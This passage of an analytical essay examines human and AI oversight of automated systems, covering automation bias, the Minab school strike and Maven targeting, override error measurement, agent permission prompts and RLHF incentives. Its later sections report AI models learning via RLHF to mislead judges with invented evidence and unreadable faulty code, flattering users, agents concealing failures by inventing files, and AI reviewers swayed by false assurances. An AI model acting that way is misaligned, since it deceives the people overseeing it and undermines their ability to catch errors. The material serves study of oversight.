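In practice the reviewer might overturn more of the correct decisions, since those that people appeal against may look more doubtful than the rest. Appeals also catch only some kinds of error. Nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, and people who don't know that a machine was involved, or don't have the time, may not appeal at all.

Another argument for human review is that somebody should be responsible for a serious decision. This argument is compatible with Green's complaint about misplaced blame. It is fair to hold a doctor responsible for accepting a wrong diagnosis if the doctor had the patient's records, enough time to read them and the power to reject the diagnosis. Without these, naming a responsible person doesn't make the decision safer.

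Human reviewers may also catch unusual cases that the machine's designers did not foresee, especially if, like the Allegheny staff, they have information the machine lacks.

### Military policy

The Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States drafted and first presented in February 2023, is not legally binding. Its Paragraph G calls for states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, so that they understand its capabilities and limits well enough to make informed judgments and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the text with a commentary.

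Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks write that such understanding will reduce the bias. The evidence for this is mixed. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians, but they were also better at recognising aircraft. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The declaration also calls for rigorous testing of military AI throughout its life, but it does not explicitly include testing whether the people trained under paragraph G catch more errors. Like Article 14, it doesn't mention wrong overrides.

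### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Minab School Strike* (Shrivastav) cites a Bloomberg investigation and gives the number of children killed as at least 123. The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform from the American company Palantir.

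Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had found that outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. The Pentagon had not released any findings by 26 November.

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, gives the most detailed description of the alleged over-reliance. According to the officials it cites, the US military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. Satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation,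 expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

If this account is right, the staff made an omission error, because they took the absence of a flag as a sign that the information was current. Whether they were biased depends on what they had been told about Maven. The absence of a warning is evidence only if the software looks for the problem. For example, a pharmacist who sees no drug-interaction alert can draw some reassurance from that only if the system checks for interactions. It isn't clear from the reports whether anyone had told the staff if Maven checked for outdated information.

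The account also suggests that oversight depends on relations among the people around a system as well as on the person at the screen. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) argues that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. In this case, analysts had apparently noticed the problem seven years earlier, but this information did not reach the people choosing targets. More vigilant officers at Central Command might still have missed it unless they had looked at recent images or had someone to ask. According to Shrivastav, the Bloomberg investigation also blamed a rushed process and deep cuts to the teams responsible for protecting civilians, whose staff the officers might have asked.

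### How blame changes what overseers do

An overseer's threshold depends partly on what happens to them after each kind of mistake. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability *p* that an output is wrong. Accepting it risks a personal penalty *A* if it is wrong, and overriding it risks a penalty *B* if it is right. An overseer who cares only about penalties will override when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as

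*p* > *B*/(*A* + *B*)

| Penalty for a missed error (*A*) | Penalty for a wrong override (*B*) | The overseer overrides when |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | the chance of an error is above about 5% |
| 1 | 1 | the chance of an error is above 50% |
| 20 | 0 | there is any chance of an error |
| 0 | 1 | the output is certain to be wrong, if then |

Overseers have a reason to override almost everything if managers punish only missed errors, and to accept almost everything if managers punish only delay. To get the override threshold it wants, an organisation has to make the penalties for missed errors and delay proportional to the harm each causes.

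Even well-chosen penalties can fail, because people can only be punished for mistakes that somebody discovers. Suppose a hospital penalises a missed error 20 times as heavily as a wrong override because it considers the error 20 times as bad, but traces only one missed error in ten back to the reviewer. The expected penalty for a missed error falls to twice that for a wrong override, and the reviewer will override only when the chance of an error is above 33%. Bail courts have the opposite imbalance. Only mistaken releases come to light, so a judge worried about blame has a reason to detain.

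Real overseers also care about their patients and their professional standards, so this calculation exaggerates how much penalties influence them. There is little direct evidence on the size of the effect. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots feel more accountable in a simulator and found no measurable change in their performance, but those pilots did not face discipline for mistakes.

Penalties also do little to improve sensitivity unless overseers can respond by checking more carefully. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, as saying that military operators have very little time to review proposed targets. Threatening them with punishment can change how many targets they approve, but it doesn't give them time to look at a satellite image.

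### What an organisation should record

Many organisations could easily count how often their overseers override the machine, but this count alone doesn't show whether they override the right outputs. Suppose a machine gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong and the overseer overrides 50. The overseer may have caught every error, or may have picked outputs at random and caught two or three. To tell the difference, the organisation needs *o* and *u*, which require some cases where it knows the right answer. These can come from planted errors, outcomes that become clear later, or independent experts who recheck a random sample.

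When errors are rare, *u* is much easier to estimate than *o*. The reviewer in the earlier example overrides 125 of 1,000 outputs, 95 of which are right, and accepts 875, 20 of which are wrong. If experts recheck all 125 overrides, they will find the 95 mistaken ones. Even if the organisation then assumes that every accepted output was right, it will calculate *u* as 95 out of 970, or 9.8%, when the true figure is 10%.

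The true value of *o* is 40%, because the reviewer missed 20 of 50 errors. To find the missed errors, experts would have to recheck accepted outputs. A random sample of 200 would contain four or five errors on average, but by chance it could easily contain two or seven, giving estimates of about 23% or 51%. Planting errors gives a more precise estimate for less work, as long as they resemble the real ones.

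The same checks show how often the machine is wrong without review. Using that rate together with *o* and *u*, the organisation can work out whether its overseers remove more errors than they add. If good estimates show that they don't, the organisation should change the review or drop it, even if the law requires it to keep a person involved for other reasons.

The organisation should also record how long each review takes and compare it with the time a proper check needs. If checking a target against recent images takes ten minutes and most approvals take one, most approvals did not include that check. A long review does not prove that the check was done, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. The average time between strikes across an operation does not measure how long anyone spent on each target. A thousand strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people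 may have worked in parallel and prepared some of the targets weeks before.

Finally, it should record who can stop the system, whether they need permission, and how long a stop takes. Drills would reveal problems that are not visible in a written procedure, such as the Patriot software still being in automatic mode when an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The record should also include what happened to people who stopped the system and turned out to be wrong. If their managers reprimanded them, others may be reluctant to stop it even though they formally have the authority.

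Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk with military AI is that nobody checks decisions afterwards, rather than whether a human or a machine makes them. Without such checks, an army can't know whether its tools, or the people overseeing them, are making things better or worse.

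## Supervising AI agents and work that people cannot easily check

An organisation can measure its overseers' errors only if it can find out which outputs were right. That is often hard with an AI *agent*, a system that carries out a task with little direction, in many steps such as reading files, writing code and running it. Some of its choices have no single right answer, and it may take more steps than anyone has time to read.

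### Analysts whose agent took sides

An analyst who picks one of two defensible methods because an AI suggested it has made neither a wrong acceptance nor a wrong override. But the AI may still have settled the result. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of this kind of deference by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*

The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative. They then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the five decisions they faced.

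| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure success | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating costs |
| How to compare farms | Adjusted levels of the outcome | Changes in the outcome over time |
| Which farms to cover | All members of the cooperative | Only farms in the programme |
| How to weight the farms | By how much they produce | Equally |
| What to recommend | Expand the programme | End it |

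In Cornelißen's (2026) study, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the agent's preferences had been assigned.

On the first four decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still agree with it half the time by chance. If the agent settled a share *f* of the decisions and participants' own preferences settled the rest, then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86, which gives *f* = 0.72. This matches the study's main estimate that reversing the agent's preference changed the share of people choosing a given option by 72 percentage points.

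When these analysts had stated a view and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's preference raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points. More often, the analyst had not yet stated a view. The agent spoke first on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Because everyone in the comparison had the same agent, the coin flips isolate the effect of the agent's preference even without a group of analysts working alone. But they can't show what these analysts would have chosen without the agent. For example, an analyst who would have picked yield per hectare anyway counts as having followed the agent if the agent favoured it.

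The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been chance (*p* = 0.069). The *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the effect could also be large. The agent may have had more influence through the earlier choices. Its assigned preferences on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism is plausible. If the programme raises yields but costs farmers a lot, the choice of measure can determine whether it looks like a success.

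Afterwards, most participants remembered what they had decided, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager reading these justifications would have little idea how much the agent had contributed, and asking the analysts directly might not help much.

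Deferring may have been reasonable. If both options are sound, following a suggestion saves effort without reducing accuracy. But it can cause problems when many people use the same agent. Suppose 100 teams would split evenly between two methods on their own, but 86 choose the first when they use an agent that always favours it. A reader of their reports may take the agreement between those 86 teams as independent support for the method. According to Cornelißen, when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

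The trial used one task with synthetic data, and an agent told to take a side probably argues for it more consistently than an ordinary agent would. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and almost a third had two years' experience or less in analysis. An agricultural economist might have firmer views on how to measure a harvest. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which matters little for a 72-point effect but is a reason for caution about borderline effects.

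They suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option, or ask for the analyst's own view first. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an article that the site labels as AI-generated, describes two experiments that tested a similar idea. When people saw the choices an agent had made without being asked, they deferred to it less and considered more alternatives, but reviewing took longer or required more mental effort. Neither experiment involved coding agents or real stakes.

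### Asking permission for each step

Many agents stop to ask permission before doing something risky, such as deleting a file. This safeguard lets a person refuse before any harm happens, but the requests come often, and answering them properly requires a lot of reading.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four rounds. In each round, a person's instruction led to around 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. Reading that output would take 10 minutes at 240 words a minute, and code usually takes longer to read than prose. People with more expertise had more to check, because the agent produced about 3,200 words per instruction for experts and 600 for novices.

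Small risks add up over a session. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of being harmful. Without review, the chance of at least one harmful action is about 18%. An attentive reviewer who catches 60% of harmful actions reduces that chance to 8%. If repetition wears the reviewer down until they catch only 20%, the chance rises to 15%, and most of the protection is lost even though the reviewer still answers every request.

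Approving also takes one click, while refusing means working out what the agent should do instead. In the emissions experiment, having to type a correction made people reject fewer figures. The person answering the request usually wants the task finished, and every prompt delays it.

The newsletter writer mvidmar reports that people approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and that in August 2026 Anthropic made "Auto mode", which removes this approval step, the default on several paid plans. mvidmar treats the approvals as almost automatic. They may well be, but an approval rate alone, like a count of overrides, doesn't show whether the decisions were correct. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93% of them.

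Another Anthropic analysis, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

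This could be better oversight, since a person who interrupts has at least noticed something. The figures aren't enough to confirm that, because people also interrupt for other reasons, such as to add a forgotten instruction, and nobody knows how many harmful actions passed without an interruption. Experienced users may also have been attempting harder tasks. The pattern may not extend far beyond programming. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface. Programmers can often find a failure within seconds by running a test, but a wrong clause in a contract may go unnoticed for years.

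Delegating more can also hide a lack of understanding. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but they completed less of the test. Participants chose how much to delegate, so part of the difference may reflect ability. Even so, a manager who counted only completed work would have ranked some weaker participants above stronger ones.

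### Spending attention where it matters

In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi make the fullest case that current agents worsen oversight. They argue that companies leave oversight to users without giving them the means to do it. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging each of the agent's requests as an expert would, remembering what the agent has already done and foreseeing what might go wrong. Users cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its written plan describes, or that code is correct because it passed its tests.

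Mitchell and colleagues' central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise agents for long periods lose both attention and skill. The loss of attention is better supported than the loss of skill. Research on rare errors gives good reason to expect attention to fade, but the evidence for lasting harm to people's judgment consists largely of self-reports and studies of other tools. The paper offers no new experiment. It considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines, and replies that a search engine returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. That difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

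Their practical proposals do not depend on the stronger claim. One is to specify in advance what the agent may do without permission, so that people can focus on the rest. Suppose a person has five minutes to review a session of 40 actions. Dividing the time evenly would allow 7.5 seconds for each action. If the agent needs permission only for the two actions that are hard to undo, the person can spend two and a half minutes on each of them.

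A person can review the remaining 38 actions later as a batch, which makes related changes easier to understand. This works only for actions that can be undone, because the agent will have already taken them. Software can check properties that need no judgment, such as whether a change touches a protected file. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log of its actions, because a person who reads only the summary can't notice what it leaves out.

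Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the overseers, for example by looking for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. This sign is ambiguous, because reviews should also get shorter if the agent has improved or the reviewer has learned where to look. Planted errors are a more direct test. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data for other purposes.

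*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also accepts that people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long tasks. It recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky an action is and how easily it can be undone, and that agents that have proved reliable face looser approval requirements.

Proving that an agent is reliable takes a lot of evidence. If an agent completes 300 actions without a harmful one, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about a third of 40-action sessions would include at least one harmful action. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 actions without harm, and the record would still apply only to tasks like those the agent had already done.

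### When human judgments train the machine

When a developer uses people's judgments to train an AI system, mistakes in those judgments can affect everything the system does afterwards, not just the output being judged. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. Developers can also train on approvals that users give during ordinary use.

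In the simplest version, an answer earns a reward of 1 if a person accepts it and 0 if they don't. People accept a share 1 − *u* of right answers and a share *o* of wrong ones, so these are the average rewards for each. The advantage of being right is the gap between them:

(1 − *u*) − *o* = 1 − *u* − *o*

For the pharmacist at the start, who overrode 10% of right doses and accepted 20% of wrong ones, the gap would be 0.7. It would be 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who accepts and rejects at random. Each percentage point of either error reduces the gap by the same amount, even when one kind of error does far more harm in practice.

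This has an odd effect on the choice of threshold. The table adds the reward gap to the earlier example, in which the reviewer has a sensitivity of 1.53 and the machine is wrong 5% of the time.

| Right outputs overridden (*u*) | Wrong outputs caught (1 − *o*) | Errors left in 1,000 | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 13% | 47 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 21% | 49 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 60% | 115 | 0.50 |
| 23% | 79% | 229 | 0.56 |

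The approval threshold that leaves the fewest errors in daily use gives by far the weakest training signal. A company that trains on its reviewers' approvals is therefore using judgments made for a different purpose. It would do better to ask some reviewers separately which answers they think are right, with no downside to rejecting one.

A small gap need not be disastrous if the mistakes are random, since more ratings can make up for it. The danger is that a model can raise its reward without improving its answers. If a share *a* of its answers are right, its average reward is

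*a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)*o*

Suppose 70% of answers are right, *u* is 10% and *o* is 40%.

| Change in the model | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| Ten more answers in every hundred are right | 0.80 |
| People accept wrong answers 10 points more often | 0.78 |
| People accept all answers 10 points more often | 0.85 |

Sounding more convincing in every case is rewarded twice as much here as a real improvement of the same size. It may also be easier to learn, since a confident tone works on any topic.

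The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers can even be negative. On questions that people can't check, they might accept 90% of polished wrong answers but only 70% of right answers that admit some doubt. The gap is then −0.2, and training favours the wrong answers. A developer could easily overlook this, because if such questions make up a fifth of the total and the gap on the rest is 0.7, the average gap is still 0.52. The model would get worse on the questions people can't check while improving on the rest.

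When people choose between a right and a wrong answer instead of judging one answer alone, accepting the wrong answer also means rejecting the right one, so the two errors become one. If they prefer the wrong answer a share *q* of the time, the gap between how often they choose the right answer and how often they choose the wrong one is 1 − 2*q*, which is negative when they are wrong more than half the time.

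*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) provided early evidence that this happens in practice. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. RLHF made the model better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the passage questions and 18 on the programming problems. If *u* stayed the same, those increases reduced the reward gap by 0.24 and 0.18.

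Nobody had trained the model to mislead, but on questions about the passages, it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. In programming, it learned to write faulty programs that passed the tests people used and were harder to read. The judges had little time, but so does someone approving dozens of requests from an agent. The models are old by now, but better models can presumably write more convincing mistakes.

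More recent evidence concerns what people like rather than what they can detect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI models endorsed users' behaviour more often than human judges did, and users preferred and trusted these models more than less flattering ones. They also cite a study of real conversations with Claude, in which people gave favourable ratings to exchanges that had left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality. Agents can also hide a failure by inventing a file or replacing a source they could not reach with one they could, and a user who approves such work rewards the concealment.

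Mitchell and colleagues suggest that all this could form a loop in which tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals produces smoother summaries, and these make careful reading even less likely. Each link is plausible, but nobody has measured the whole loop. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for it by tracking whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. As a remedy, they suggest training on approvals only after checking them against an independent measure of oversight quality, which in the terms used here means estimating *u* and *o* first.

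### Critique and debate

If people accept wrong answers because checking takes too much effort, one solution is to use more AI to make checking easier. This is a central idea in *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably judge unaided.

The simplest method is *critique*, in which a second AI points out possible flaws and the human judge decides whether they are real. A good critique shows the judge which parts of the work to check.

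Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong outputs and 30% of correct ones (the numbers here are invented). A reviewer examines only the flagged outputs and rejects 75% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the reviewer examines 325 and rejects 30 wrong outputs and about 28 correct ones. If each wrongly rejected output again becomes an error, about 48 errors remain. The unaided reviewer also caught 30 wrong outputs, but had to examine all 1,000 and left 115 errors.

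The saving comes with a new weakness, because no one checks the ten wrong outputs that the critic didn't flag. If the critic tends to miss the same errors that the first model makes, and flags only 40% of wrong outputs, the reviewer catches 15 of the 50. About 63 errors then remain, more than the 50 with no review.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) tested AI critics on computer code. The critics found more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported problems that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The people helped mostly by preventing wrong overrides, whereas a human in the loop is usually expected to prevent wrong acceptances.

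In *debate*, two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person, the judge, decides between them. In a common version of the experiment, the question is about a long story that only the debaters can read. They quote passages to support their answers and reply to each other, and the judge sees only these arguments and quotations. If one debater makes a false claim that sounds convincing, the other has a strong incentive to quote the sentence that contradicts it. The judge might then settle the question by reading one paragraph instead of a 5,000-word story, which would take 20 minutes.

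Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and consultants. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with debate and 74% with a consultant. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and found that human judges were 88% accurate with debate, compared with 60% for judges who had no help.

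These percentages do not translate directly into *u* and *o*. When a judge must choose between two answers and one is right, accepting the wrong answer and rejecting the right one are the same mistake. An overseer normally sees one answer and has to decide whether to accept it, and both available answers may be bad. Consultancy is closer to this, but its average accuracy can hide a large difference between the two error rates. If a consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, 74% accuracy could mean that judges accepted 90% of right answers and 42% of wrong ones, or that they accepted 74% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones.

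People often already have an opinion on the question they are judging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. They were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate when two AI advisers debated than when they consulted one. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs most, but people who started out sceptical also became somewhat more accurate. The judges could draw on what they already knew about these topics, so it is less clear that debate would help with technical work they can't follow at all.

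The agent in Anthropic's trial behaved like a consultant, since it argued honestly for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other. A second agent arguing for the other option would have made it obvious that the analysts had a choice, but it could not have told them which option was correct, since both were defensible.

What an AI assistant shows people also affects how much they rely on it when it is wrong. Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by having people check factual claims in AI output with an AI assistant. The assistant made them more accurate overall, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This fits the idea that help is most useful when it makes checking easier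 without supplying a conclusion to copy. But evidence can also mislead people, and the physicians who gave up right answers about skin disease had mostly done so after reading sources that seemed to support the AI.

### AI reviewers that trust their tools

People can't read everything an agent does, so developers increasingly have other AI systems review it. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but it may still accept another system's output without checking. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) found that AI models do this more with some kinds of evidence than with others.

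Researchers asked language models to look for security flaws in functions, which are small units of a computer program. The functions came in 916 pairs, each with one version containing a known flaw and another in which programmers had fixed it. A conventional program analysed the code first and passed its notes to the model. Some notes were true, and others were fabricated claims that a missing safety check was present or that an existing one was missing. The models could see the code, so they could have verified every note. Eleven configurations of models from four companies carried out 16,572 audits in all.

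True notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, which could be chance. False assurances lowered the detection of flaws by up to 19 points compared with true notes about the same parts of the code. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. In a replication with seven new models, false assurances still moved verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms did, by an average of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24).

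In the terms used for human oversight, the models were prone to omission errors but fairly resistant to commission errors. This is because an alarm directs attention to a particular place, which is easy to check, while an assurance gives no reason to look anywhere. People make the same mistake when they treat a missing alert as a sign of safety. The mistake is especially problematic for a reviewer whose job is to catch flaws, since an attacker trying to hide one would naturally offer reassurance.

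Instructions to be careful did not reliably help. The best instruction worked on the first set of functions but failed on new ones. Having the model check each note against the code in a separate step, then showing it which notes had failed, worked better. For one model, this raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points (*p* = 0.002) and did no harm when the notes were true. For a second model, the gain was half as large and not significant. Liu and Gao tested isolated functions in C and C++, and real tools make subtler mistakes than those in the fabricated notes, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a full review.

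AI reviewers can also follow an opinion given without evidence. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), four AI judges decided whether agents had completed their tasks. The researchers then added a remark to each judge's instructions that contradicted its original verdict. Even when the remark came from someone who admitted having "only skimmed this quickly", the judges abandoned between 4% and 15% of their correct verdicts, depending on the set of tasks. The rates for individual judges ranged from 7% to 14%.

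A developer who adds a second AI reviewer should therefore keep the first reviewer's verdict from it, for the same reason that two radiologists read a scan separately. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval and goes along with it half the time without checking, 12% do.[^6]

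[^6]: The first reviewer approves 20% of harmful actions. The second approves half of those without checking and 20% of the other half, so both reviewers approve 0.20 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 12% of harmful actions.
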